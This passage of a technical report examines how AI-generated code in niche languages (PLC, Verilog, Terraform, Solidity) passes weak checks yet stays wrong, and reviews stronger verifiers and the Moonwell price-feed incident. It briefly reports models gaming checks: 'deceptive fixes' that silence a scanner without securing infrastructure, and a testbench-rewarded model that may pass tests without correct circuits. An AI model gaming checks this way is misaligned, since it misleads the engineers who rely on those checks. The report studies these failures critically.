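The model had also written the properties for the proof, and two of them contained the same mistake. They stated that the controller may open the gripper only when X22 is on, and the accompanying explanation described X22 as the signal that the receiver is ready. The model checker then correctly confirmed that the controller never opened the gripper without that signal.

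The checker could not detect the deadlock because it had no model of the equipment. It let each input take any value at any time, so it also checked runs in which the receiver reports a workpiece that the gripper is still holding. The program works in those runs, but they can't happen in a real plant unless the sensor is broken.

As a precaution, Agents4PLC derived the properties from the task description without showing the model the code. But in this case the error came from misinterpreting the description, and the same model had used that description to produce both the code and the properties.

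The model checker would have found that this program never finishes its task if someone had added the assumption that X22 stays off until the gripper opens and the requirement that the task eventually finishes. Writing that assumption requires interpreting the signal correctly, so it should come from an engineer who knows the machine or from the supplier's documentation, not from the model that wrote the controller.

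Kim and colleagues recorded no safety violation from this fault, and an operator would soon notice a gripper that never opens. But a misreading that made the gripper open too early could pass the same kind of proof and cause it to drop the workpiece. Kim and colleagues present the case as one way a proof can mislead and do not estimate how common it is.

### Chip modules that pass their tests

For Verilog, the comparison comes from *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025), which uses designs from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures small chips for many contributors at once. For each of 1,114 tasks, the researchers removed one module from a design and asked a model to recreate it from the rest of the circuit.

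The weaker check was the testbench that came with each project. Of the modules with valid syntax, 95 to 97 percent passed it.

The stronger check was formal equivalence. A tool connects the original module and the new one to the same inputs, and a solver searches for any input that makes their outputs differ. For modules with memory, the solver also compares their behaviour over up to 30 clock cycles. Even the best models passed this check only about 20 percent of the time.

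Qwen3 Coder, the best of the 11 models, wrote valid Verilog in 86.8 percent of attempts and an equivalent module in 23.4 percent. If 96 percent of its valid modules passed their testbenches, then out of 100 attempts:

- 13 failed on syntax
- 83 passed the testbench
- 23 of those 83 were equivalent to the original, and 60 were not.

About 72 percent of the accepted modules differed from the original in some way that the tests missed. The testbenches rejected only about one in twenty of the modules that were valid but not equivalent to the original.

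The testbenches were poor. The median one reached a coverage score of 67 percent and contained a single assertion, so in a typical project most outputs could have been wrong and the test would still have passed. Professional chip teams would test far more thoroughly. On CVDP, another Verilog benchmark, more than half of the valid modules failed their testbenches, so better tests do catch many errors.

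The 72 percent figure also overstates the number of real faults. The models never received a specification of the missing module and had to infer its function from the surrounding circuit. A module that differs from the original only for inputs that never occur in the full chip would work, but the tool would count it as wrong. Many of the wrong modules were partly right, and Qwen3 Coder reproduced about two-thirds of the logic on average. However, the tool could miss a fault that takes more than 30 cycles to appear.

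All 11 models in the study have open weights, and all are now old. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with both simulation and formal equivalence checking. It used a different set of tasks for each method, so its results can't show how many modules pass one check and fail the other. VeriReason, a model trained with testbench results as its reward, did well for its size on the simulated tasks but was hardly better than ordinary coding models on the formally checked ones. It may have learned to pass testbenches more than to write correct circuits.

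### Terraform files that are valid but insecure

A Terraform file that passes `validate` can still be insecure, describe the wrong infrastructure, or fail to produce a workable plan.

In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) measured validity, planning and security on the same files. Seven models wrote Terraform for 17 scenarios involving storage, encryption keys and networks on Amazon's cloud. Some prompts didn't mention security, some gave general security advice, and the most detailed listed rule identifiers from two security scanners, Checkov and Trivy, and the settings those rules require. The scanner columns below cover valid files written from the detailed prompts.

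| Model | Passes `validate` | Of those, passes `plan` | Passes Trivy | Passes Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 25.9% | 93.9% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The models rank differently from column to column. GPT-5.4 wrote the most valid files but the fewest that led to a working plan. WizardCoder was nearly as good as Gemini at writing valid files but almost never wrote a secure one. Vargas and colleagues conclude that the three properties are partly independent and that none can stand in for another, though seven models were too few to test this formally.

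Prompts made a large difference for the stronger models. When the prompt didn't mention security, Claude Opus 4 produced four files that passed Trivy and none that passed Checkov. With the detailed prompts, 124 of 134 files passed Trivy. GPT-5.4 did worse with the detailed prompts than with general advice, because it attempted more complicated set-ups and got the connections between resources wrong.

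These failures are not all equally serious. Of the 413 failed plans, 346 failed because the file declared a variable without giving it a value, which a user could often supply in a minute. A file fails Checkov if it breaks any applicable rule, and the rules that files broke most often require event notifications for storage and a copy of the data in another region. Many users don't need a second copy and wouldn't want to pay for one. Trivy's findings, which the team limited to medium severity or higher, are probably closer to what most people mean by insecure. No file from the detailed prompts passed Checkov but failed Trivy.

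### Compared with files that people write

Scanners also flag problems in human-written code, so a failure rate for models means little without a comparison. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran three scanners on 1,196 generated files and on 634 templates that people had written for public repositories. The generated files came from 12 model set-ups and covered Terraform and other infrastructure formats.

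Larger files have fewer findings per resource, whoever writes them, so Shaw compared only files of similar size. Files from every model set-up had between 3.2 and 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human files. The ratio was 4.9 for files with a single resource and fell to 1.4 for files with twenty or more, where the difference could have been due to chance. Reviewers tend to look hardest at long files and may overlook problems in a short one, such as a five-line storage bucket, because it seems too simple to be wrong.

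After the first version of the paper, an outside researcher found a serious weakness in the comparison. Of the 100 prompts, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so a model could get a finding for following instructions. Without those prompts, every set-up still had at least 2.4 times as many findings as the human files. Only 15 prompts described a task without asking for anything secure or insecure, and these would give the fairest estimate of what models do by default. The ratio for them was 4.0 by Shaw's classification of the prompts and 2.5 by the outside researcher's.

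The people whose files Shaw used weren't working on the same tasks as the models, and many of their templates were tidy examples for others to copy. A finding also means that a file breaks a rule, not that an attacker could exploit it. So models probably write less secure infrastructure files than people who publish theirs, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Like Vargas and colleagues, Shaw found that validity didn't predict security. As far as the data could show, set-ups that produced more valid files had neither more nor fewer findings per resource.

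### The right syntax for the wrong infrastructure

A scanner can't check whether a program builds what the user asked for. For that, someone has to write a policy specifying what the finished infrastructure must contain. IaC-Eval, a benchmark of 458 Terraform tasks, includes such a policy and a reference solution for each task.

According to *IaC Generation with LLMs*, only 59 percent of the benchmark's reference solutions passed planning when the team ran them. Some had syntax errors, and others referred to missing files or used settings that Amazon's provider software no longer supports. The team also had to correct 117 of the 458 policies, some of which rejected valid solutions just for differing from the reference. Experts had written the reference solutions as models of correct work, so new users shouldn't be surprised when a generated file fails to plan.

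After the corrections, the team tested GPT-4o. It produced 170 files that passed the technical checks, and 46 of them, or 27 percent, failed the policy for their task. The paper sorts the errors by their apparent cause.

| What went wrong | Errors found by technical checks | Errors found only by the policies |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact, such as a setting that doesn't exist | 65.0% | 23.8% |
| Something missing | 26.5% | 28.6% |
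| A poor fit with the request or the rest of the file | 7.0% | 47.6% |
| Broken structure | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The technical checks mostly caught settings that the model had made up. Of 326 unsupported arguments, 309 had apparently never existed in any version of the provider. The errors that passed these checks were more often real resources that didn't suit the request. Someone who judged the model by its error messages would think its main problem was getting names wrong, and might miss the cases where it had built the wrong thing.

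In one example, the prompt specified a serverless cluster for Amazon's MSK messaging service, but GPT-4o created an ordinary one, which the customer has to size and pay for differently. The prompt also specified three broker nodes, which users can't set on a serverless cluster, so the contradiction may explain the error. In another, the model left out the setting that makes an environment a web server. Terraform uses that type by default, so the file would probably have worked, and the policy looks too strict. The paper classifies only 42 errors as this kind, so a few doubtful ones matter.

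Better information about Terraform mostly helped with technical errors. Giving GPT-4o structured documentation raised the share of files that passed the technical checks from 37 to 75 percent, and the share that also met the request from 27 to 63 percent. If both figures come from the same set-up, the proportion of accepted files that were wrong fell from 27 to 17 percent, but the number of these wrong files rose from 46 to about 58 because many more files passed the checks.

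*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) describes "failure promotion", in which code that gets past an earlier check fails a later one. The study checked code generated for 186 tasks with `validate`, `plan` and a set of policy rules, in that order. Better retrieval and repair cut the number of files that failed `validate` from 144 to 43. The number that failed the policy rules grew modestly because more files reached that stage, and a team without policy rules would have missed this increase.

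Repairs can go wrong in a similar way. *TerraProbe* (2026) examines files that a model had changed to remove a security finding. It reports that 83.3 percent of the repairs removed the finding, but only 39.6 percent led to a successful plan. Some passed the scanner and the plan without making the infrastructure safer, and the paper calls these "deceptive fixes". For example, if a scanner rule requires a storage bucket to have an access policy, a model could satisfy the rule with a policy that gives everyone access. The paper recommends comparing the plan before and after the repair, and having a person review any change to a security-sensitive setting.

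When Vargas and colleagues returned the scanners' findings to GPT-5.4, the share of valid files that passed Trivy rose from 18 to 61 percent. Many of those repairs are probably real improvements, but a pass from Trivy was weaker evidence after the revision than before because the model had seen Trivy's findings. The share that passed Checkov rose only from 0.5 to 2.8 percent.

### Languages without a stronger check

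Every figure in this section depends on a stronger check that somebody built. Kim and colleagues needed simulated equipment for 100 tasks, and the Terraform studies relied on scanners that several companies maintain. An in-house language with only a parser has no such check to find errors in the programs the parser accepts. The recorded error count will stay at zero until something breaks, and a manager could easily mistake that for evidence that the programs are reliable.

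The same selection happens within the languages that researchers can measure. Ghorab and colleagues started with 3,062 Verilog tasks and tested whether their tool could prove each original module equivalent to itself, which should be the easiest case. It succeeded on only 1,114 without manual adjustment, and they dropped the rest. In PLCWorld, Agents4PLC's model checker timed out on most tasks, and GPT-5.5's programs for those tasks did much worse than its programs for the tasks the checker could finish. If this is typical, the programs that are hardest to check contain more errors than the ones that appear in the statistics.

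Newer models have since overtaken all those tested in these experiments, the most recent of which were GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The Terraform security tests used models available in May 2026, and the count of intent errors comes from the much older GPT-4o. Current models would very likely do better on the hard factory tasks, where overall success rose from 2 percent with GPT-4o to 63 percent with GPT-5.5. But a weak check could well miss a larger share of their remaining errors, as it did with GPT-5.5.

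A company without a stronger check can still estimate how many accepted programs are faulty by having an expert thoroughly review 100 of them, chosen at random, with the requirements and the real equipment or generator to hand. If the expert found faults in 20, the true share of faulty programs would probably be between 13 and 29 percent, plus any faulty programs the expert missed. The review would take weeks of skilled work, and the company would have to repeat it after changing models.

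## Engineering reports on building the missing checker

A company whose language has only a parser can build a better checker, and AI models can now do much of the work. But a new checker can have errors, and some of these make an assistant's code worse than it would be with no checker.

### A language server that raised false alarms

Steyert-Woods, who works for the build-and-test service CircleCI, spent about a month in September and October 2026 on the language server for CircleCI's configuration files. Claude produced most of the 333 changes the team merged, while Steyert-Woods mostly chose what to measure and then read the results.

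CircleCI already had a reliable check, a command that sends the file to the real compiler. But the command runs only when an agent calls it, needs a network connection, and doesn't show where in the file the errors are. A language server reports errors after every edit, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passes those reports straight to the model. The existing language server hadn't kept up with changes to the language, and some of the errors it reported were false.

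Claude could compare its work with three sources of correct answers:

- **The source code of CircleCI's two compilers.** If the compiler accepts something, the language server must not report an error.
- **The compiler's own test files.** There were nearly 700, and about 300 of them came with the errors that the compiler should report. They showed, for instance, that one kind of job definition may expand into at most 128 jobs, whereas the server allowed 10,000.
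- **Real configurations from the company's repositories.** These all ran correctly, so any error that the server reported in them was a false alarm.

The first survey of real configurations found 770 errors in 599 files. A single fix to how the server handled orbs, which are reusable packages of configuration, removed 484 of them. Some files refer to an orb by its web address, but the server looked for it in the public registry and reported it missing. It then reported another error for every job or command that the file took from that orb.

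A person who knows that the file works can ignore such a message, but an agent will probably try to fix the "error". It might delete the reference to the orb, or replace it with a public one that has a similar name. Steyert-Woods therefore considers a wrong error message worse than none. Suppose 900 of 1,000 files are correct and the server reports false errors in a fifth of those, or 180. If the agent breaks half of the 180 while trying to fix them, it has broken 90 working files, almost as many as the 100 that were wrong to begin with.

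The server also has to handle half-finished edits without crashing, because a crash stops it from checking any open file. Tests found five crashes by entering each configuration one token at a time, cutting lines short and sending malformed input.

With the repaired server, Claude rewrote the configuration for one of the company's web applications in a single pass. It deleted more than 5,000 lines, and the new version ran correctly the first time. This is one success, with no comparison to Claude working without the server. The server is also no stricter than the compiler, so both accept a valid file that does the wrong thing.

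A company with an in-house language could copy much of this approach if it has a working generator and a stock of old files. It should set some of those files aside for the final test, because files used to guide the repairs can't be used for that test too.

### Translating PLC code for an existing verifier

A team can also translate its language into one that a mature checking tool already supports. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC+*, did this for PLC programs, using a model checker called ESBMC. For Structured Text, the process is as follows:

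1. The MATIEC compiler turns the program into C.
2. The tool places the C code in an endless loop, in which each pass represents one scan.
3. At the start of each pass, every input can take any value.
4. At the end of each pass, the tool checks properties from a short list that an engineer has written, such as "these two outputs are never on together".
5. ESBMC searches for a sequence of inputs that violates a property, or proves that there is none.

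Ladder diagrams, a graphical PLC language that resembles relay wiring, skip the C stage. The tool translates them directly into ESBMC's internal format.

Many PLC verifiers use bounded model checking, which examines only the first k scans. If a scan takes 10 milliseconds, a bound of 1,000 scans covers ten seconds of operation. A program that switches off a safety interlock after 10,000 scans would pass. ESBMC-PLC+ instead uses k-induction, which can cover every future scan. It has to establish two facts:

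- The property holds in the first k scans.
- Whenever the property has held for k scans in a row, it also holds in the next one.

With k = 2, the first fact covers scans 1 and 2, and the second extends the property to scan 3, then scan 4, and so on for every later scan. But the second fact must hold from any combination of stored values, including some that the program can never reach, so the method can fail to prove a true property. The tool then needs a larger k or extra facts about the program.

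Speed matters too, because the model checker in Agents4PLC ran out of time on most of the PLCWorld tasks. On ladder programs with two timers, ESBMC took at most 0.2 seconds, while nuXmv, another model checker that can give unbounded proofs, took 85 to 107 seconds. With eight timers, nuXmv didn't finish within two minutes. A timer can hold 32,768 values, and ESBMC can cover all of them in one formula. But the comparison covers only four ladder programs, each in a safe and an unsafe version. The Structured Text route also depends on MATIEC, which rejected 31 of PLCWorld's 100 reference programs.

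Only one of the 18 programs in the evaluation is in Structured Text, and its result is doubtful. The program should run motor A first, then stop it after a delay and start motor B. ESBMC proved the first property, which forbids the motors from running together. The second property forbids B from running while A is off, and ESBMC found a violation of it in 118 milliseconds. Dantas and colleagues describe this violation as a real safety defect. But the two properties together forbid B from running at all. The program is meant to end with B on and A off, so the mistake appears to be in the second property, not the program.

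Errors in translation can be just as misleading. An earlier version of the tool ignored timers in graphical ladder diagrams. In its translated version of a traffic-light controller, the orange light stayed off and the other outputs never changed, so the tool found that every safety property held. The new version models the timers and proves the properties for the full controller.

In *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+*, the same team (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) found a similar gap in other ladder verifiers, which discard the contents of function blocks. These verifiers cannot distinguish a clean program from one with sabotage code hidden in those blocks. After the team added the missing translation, its tool caught 149 of 150 sabotaged programs in one benchmark. On a later version with more complicated arithmetic, it caught only 49 percent because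 the solver ran out of time, though users can see a timeout, unlike a false "safe" result.

### Bugs in established simulators

Tools that engineers have used for years also contain errors. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (Zheng, Qu and Lyu, 2026) tested the Verilog simulators Verilator, Icarus Verilog and ModelSim. GPT-4 wrote batches of 1,000 designs that used rarely tested parts of the language. The team ran the usable designs through all three simulators with the same inputs and compared the results.

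The tests exposed 16 bugs, 15 of them new, though several are close variants of one another. Half were parser errors, such as accepting an illegal use of an operator. The most serious were three in Verilator that gave wrong simulation results without any warning. One involved two lines that should take effect in order:

```
sum = a + stored;
stored = b;
```

If `a` is 1, `stored` is 5 and `b` is 10, `sum` should be 6. Verilator used the new value of `stored` and calculated 11. An engineer could then approve a faulty circuit, or spend days looking for a fault in a correct one. The paper can't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the designs were written to use rare features.

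Running a second simulator can reveal such bugs, but a disagreement doesn't always mean that one of the tools is wrong. In the most productive batch, 41 designs behaved differently in different simulators, and the Verilog standard permits many such differences. For example, if two blocks assign different values to the same variable on the same clock edge, the variable may end up with either value. None of the three simulators warned about this. A niche language rarely has a second implementation, though CircleCI had two compilers.

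Testing a compiler this way has become fairly cheap. SemiAnalysis describes an engineer who used AI to write fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of test inputs, for AMD's and NVIDIA's compilers. A few days of this work cost about $1,000 in model fees. Having many agents read the compiler code cost more than $10,000 in a few hours, and the bugs they found were less severe on average. A company could use a fuzzer to test its in-house generator, but it would need a way to recognise wrong output.

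### A testbench that caught a duplicate transfer

AI-written checkers can also find faults that people miss. In *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis*, Kumar (2026), who works at Arm, had GPT-4-turbo write a testbench for a bridge that passes requests from a chip's fast internal bus (AHB) to a simpler bus for peripherals (APB). The model worked from a structured specification that listed the interfaces, the protocol rules and the situations to test.

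The testbench showed that the bridge sometimes sent the same transfer twice. This happened only when requests arrived without a gap, the peripheral was slow to respond, and each request carried a single item. The duplicate could corrupt the peripheral's internal state without causing an error on the AHB side.

The AI-written testbench counted transfers on both buses and detected that one request had produced two transfers. A testbench made from a standard template missed the fault because it checked each bus separately. An expert's handwritten testbench also missed it because it had no test for that combination of conditions.

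The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the specification it was given explicitly required tests of back-to-back requests with a slow peripheral. The person who wrote the specification therefore deserves part of the credit. An expert would have to write a testbench from the same list to separate the two contributions. The comparison also covers only one fault in one design.

The savings in labour are clearer. The AI-written testbench took 20 hours to reach its first passing simulation, compared with 96 for the manual one, and cost between $14 and $22 in model fees. People had to correct 97 of its 4,623 lines. The 20 hours don't include writing the specification or the four to eight hours of set-up for each family of protocols. AHB and APB have published rules that the framework can use, but Kumar found that for a custom protocol, someone has to write the rules by hand before the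 method works properly.

A duplicate transfer is a logic bug, an error in which a program breaks its own rules without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. So a company may not need an elaborate framework to start looking for them.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

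The most ambitious attempt to build the missing checks is a project by Anthropic and the startup Theorem. Proving security properties of compiled code used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude did this for 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass generated inputs to a library and watch for crashes. The project turned these tests into proofs:

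1. Software converted each fuzz test into a formal statement. In outline, the statement is that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
2. Claude tried to prove the statement about the compiled program, using a mathematical model of the RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.
3. Where a bug made the statement false, the bug had to be fixed before a proof was possible.
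4. The proof checker Rocq accepted or rejected each proof.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) stresses that the guarantees cover only the 239 ways the fuzz tests call the libraries. A function that no fuzz test calls may still crash.

The Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) says that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. Nobody could read that many lines, but the proof checker makes reading them unnecessary. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker, a small and carefully verified program, will reject it. This is the case from the theoretical section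 in which the false acceptance rate is close to zero and retrying does no harm.

### What a niche language would need

Three things made this project possible, and most niche languages have only the third.

| Requirement | The 123 libraries | Structured Text | Terraform | In-house language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal meaning | Model of RISC-V and Linux | Exists for the standard core; vendors' own blocks need more work | Would need a model of the cloud provider | Someone has to write it |
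| Specification | Existing fuzz tests | Safety rules for each machine | The customer's intentions | Business rules, often unwritten |
| Trusted proof checker | Rocq | Can reuse an existing one | Can reuse an existing one | Can reuse an existing one |

A formal meaning, or formal semantics, is a precise mathematical account of what every construct in a language does. The project worked with compiled code, so it didn't need to write one for each source language. In principle, the same approach works for any niche language that compiles to ordinary machine code, and it removes the need to trust the compiler, but each type of processor needs its own model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar proof for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, and the project combined frontier models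 with guidance from human experts.

Verifying compiled code doesn't help with Terraform, because a Terraform file isn't a program that runs on a processor. The generator for BMW's language produces Java and TypeScript, so a team could verify that output, but the team would still need a statement of what each financial product should do.

The specification is probably the biggest obstacle. "It doesn't crash" is a useful property for almost any C library, and the fuzz tests already existed. For a gripper, the important property is that the lift never starts without a held workpiece, and an engineer has to specify that. Sometimes a public standard can serve as the specification. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its format. In-house languages rarely have a published standard.

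### What a proof checker can't check

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from certain definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that it doesn't confirm that the definitions match the real program or that the theorem expresses what people want. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their examples are specific enough to judge on their merits.

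In one report, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its servers in agreement, which it does with an algorithm called Raft. Claude returned essentially the published description of Raft, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. This resembles the "closest-match trap" with unfamiliar libraries. Across frontier models, formal descriptions like this scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

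The other example starts with a deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. A model translated the claim into Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker, and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim has a valid proof. A PLC property could go wrong in the same way if it assumed a combination of sensor readings that never occurs.

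For the first problem, Tolmach and Klaus recommend a mechanical translator over a language model, because correcting a translation rule fixes the translation of every program that uses it. A team can also run the original program and its formal model on the same random inputs and compare the results. This doesn't prove that they match, but it would probably have exposed the traffic light that never changed. Category Labs found in its work on the Monad blockchain that a proof about a design can miss faults where the code departs from that design.

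Software that a proved program depends on can also fail. In one project, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib in Lean and proved it correct. Claude then helped test it. 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code, but the testing found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, according to results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that compiled Lean programs rely on, according to kirancodes.me.

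Checking the checker means identifying the assumptions it depends on. The Ethereum Foundation listed the assumptions behind a set of Lean proofs about SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. They included the core of Lean's proof checker, the extraction of the system's rules into Lean and the translation of the official RISC-V specification. A reviewer also has to look for axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. People have to read a list like this, but it is much shorter than the proofs. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a team found this trusted part harder to write than the proofs.

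If the same model writes the program, the formal model and the specification, all three may contain the same misreading, as happened with the gripper that never opened. The CircleCI project avoided this because its compilers, test files and working configurations existed before Claude started.

### Costs and unpublished failures

These projects show that a small team can now build or repair a serious checker, sometimes within weeks and for modest model fees. We can't tell from them how often such attempts succeed, because companies tend to write about projects that went well. Several of the reports come from firms that sell the model, the service or the verification work. The teams also had unusual resources (compiler source code, verification specialists or published protocol rules) that a factory with two PLC programmers lacks.

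The developer of Fiducia, a programming language, published an account of a failed attempt to finish a difficult Rocq proof with Claude. Over four days, Claude compiled and fixed the proof more than 3,000 times, at a cost of about $3,000. Its proof scripts were nearly right but never compiled cleanly, and five intermediate results remained unproved. Rocq lets an author mark such results as "admitted" and continue as if they were true, so anyone who receives an AI-written proof should search for that word. The developer knew that this attempt had failed, but an AI-written linter could miss most errors without giving any sign of it.

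A company can test for that by planting known faults in working files before it relies on a new checker. If the checker rejects all of 60 randomly chosen faults, the company can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of faults of that kind. The faults should come from past incidents and from people who know the equipment, since a model that helped write the checker may plant only the kinds of fault the checker was written to catch.

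## Incidents in use and what is known about human review

In February 2026, two organisations had losses that became public after they worked with Claude in a specialised language. Moonwell lost money because of a fault in its Solidity code, and a Terraform command deleted DataTalks.Club's live database.

### Moonwell: a $2,200 asset priced at $1.12

Moonwell is a lending service that runs as a set of smart contracts on several blockchains. Borrowers deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral is worth too little compared with the debt, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral of similar value in return. This is called a liquidation, and automated programs (bots) constantly look for chances to carry one out. The contracts value the collateral using a price feed, also called an oracle, which is unrelated to a test oracle.

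One kind of collateral is cbETH, a token from the exchange Coinbase that represents ether (ETH) plus the rewards it has earned. At the time, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH, and one ETH was worth about $1,960. Multiplying the two gives a cbETH price of about $2,200.

BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) explains the technical cause, and Rekt's *Moonwell*, by an anonymous author, adds the history of the change:

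1. A contributor submitted pull request 578, a proposed set of changes to Moonwell's code. It would move all remaining markets on two blockchains to a new type of price-feed contract from Chainlink, a supplier of price data.
2. For cbETH on one of those blockchains, the configuration named `cbETHETH_ORACLE`, a feed that gives the price in ETH. It should have named a composite feed that also multiplies by the dollar price of ETH.
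3. Reviewers approved the change, and Moonwell's members passed it with 99.1 percent in favour.
4. The change took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February. From then on, Moonwell valued one cbETH at $1.12.
5. Bots started liquidating loans in the same block, the batch of transactions that contained the change.
6. Four minutes later Anthias Labs, which manages risk for Moonwell, noticed the price and cut the limit on new cbETH borrowing to almost nothing.
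7. Liquidations of existing loans continued, because correcting the feed required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

Bots took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million. Moonwell also had $1.78 million of bad debt, meaning loans that borrowers are unlikely to repay.

Both borrowers and Moonwell lost money, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a borrower has deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. Moonwell now values the deposit at $11.20, so a bot repays about $11 of the loan and takes all 10 cbETH. The borrower keeps the $10,000 but has lost $22,000 of collateral and has little reason to repay the rest. Moonwell is left with an unsecured loan of about $9,989.

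A few users also exploited the wrong price by depositing a little collateral and borrowing cbETH, which Moonwell now valued at almost nothing. Someone could borrow 70 cbETH, worth $154,000, against a deposit of $100, because Moonwell would record the loan as $78. Debts in cbETH made up $1.03 million of the total.

The liquidations affected 181 users, according to The Cryptonomist (2026), and Moonwell's members were due to vote on compensating them from its treasury and future fees.

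### The checks that the change passed

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Solidity compiler | Accepted the code |
| Review by GitHub's Copilot, another AI assistant | Four comments, none about the wrong feed |
| Human code review | Approved |
| Test that the price is above zero | 1.12 is above zero |
| Test that the price is plausible | Did not exist |
| Members' vote | 99.1 percent in favour |
| Limits on plausible prices in the running contracts | Did not exist |
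| Monitoring | Noticed the error after four minutes |

These checks were far from independent. Claude, Copilot, the human reviewers and the voters all looked at the same change, and many voters presumably trusted that the developers had checked it.

The error was also hard to see because the change showed reviewers the name of a feed rather than a price. To find the fault in the code, they had to know or look up that `cbETHETH_ORACLE` doesn't give a price in dollars. If the proposal had listed each asset's price before and after the change, a voter who couldn't read Solidity could have noticed that $1.12 was wrong.

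An earlier proposal had moved three feeds to the new type of contract. That trial couldn't reveal this error because each asset has its own line in the configuration. The monitoring worked quickly, but four minutes was far too slow to stop bots that acted within the same block.

### Why the compiler accepted a price in the wrong currency

Chainlink's *AggregatorV3Interface v0.2.3 API Reference* lists a feed's answer as an `int256`, a whole number that can be positive or negative. Prices in ETH and prices in dollars both have this type, so Solidity's type checker can't distinguish them.

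Some languages do keep track of what a number measures. Trail of Bits' *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis* (2026) gives the example of F#, a general-purpose language in which a programmer can attach units to numbers. Once the programmer has declared the units, the calculation for cbETH could look like this:

```
let ratio    = 1.12<ETH/cbETH>
let ethPrice = 1964.0<USD/ETH>
let wrong : float<USD/cbETH> = ratio
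let right : float<USD/cbETH> = ratio * ethPrice
```

The compiler rejects the third line because it uses a value in ETH per cbETH where the program needs dollars per cbETH. It accepts the fourth line, in which ETH cancels out.

Solidity developers can only write units in comments, which the compiler ignores. Reserve Protocol marks its prices `D27{UoA/tok}`, which means units of account per token, stored with 27 decimal places. If two contracts use different numbers of decimal places, the numbers they store for the same price can differ by a factor of a billion. In an audit of another protocol, CAP Labs, the security firm Trail of Bits found a function that expected an amount of tokens but was given the token's number of decimal places. The code compiled because both are whole numbers.

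A language model can supply some of the missing information. The firm's plugin for Claude, which it describes in Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026), works in four stages:

1. One agent lists the basic units in the project, such as each token and the currency for prices.
2. Other agents write a unit next to each important variable and calculation.
3. The plugin carries these labels over to the functions that call, or are called by, the labelled code, and tries to repair labels that were too vague.
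4. It reports any assignment, calculation or function call in which the units disagree.

The firm tested the plugin on unit errors from its own unpublished audits. The plugin found 93 percent of them on average, compared with 50 percent for an ordinary prompt. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate, which would affect how useful the plugin is, as CircleCI's language server showed.

The plugin might well have caught the Moonwell error, since the feed's name strongly suggests its unit. But if the model had labelled the feed "dollars" because the surrounding contract expects dollars, all the units would have matched and the plugin would have missed the error. F# has the same weakness with numbers that come from outside the program. They have no unit until a programmer assigns one, and the compiler can't check whether that unit is correct.

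### The test that was missing

Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, whom Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes, argued that an automated integration test catches this kind of error whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Moonwell had tests, but none that checked whether prices were plausible. One way to write such a test is to run the proposal on a copy of the blockchain and compare the price before and after (the function names are only for illustration):

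```
uint256 priceBefore = oracle.getPrice(cbETH);
executeProposal();
uint256 priceAfter = oracle.getPrice(cbETH);
assertApproxEqRel(priceAfter, priceBefore, 0.05e18);
```

The last line fails if the price has changed by more than 5 percent. A new type of feed contract shouldn't change any prices, so a fall of 99.9 percent would have stopped the release. The old price is the test oracle, and it doesn't depend on whoever wrote the new configuration. The test would miss an error already in the old feed unless it had a price from another source, such as an exchange.

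Limits in the running contracts are harder to set, because cryptocurrency prices sometimes collapse. A contract that rejected any price fall of more than 20 percent would block liquidations in a real crash, when a lender needs them most. But almost any reasonable limit would have rejected a fall of 99.9 percent in one block.

### How far AI was to blame

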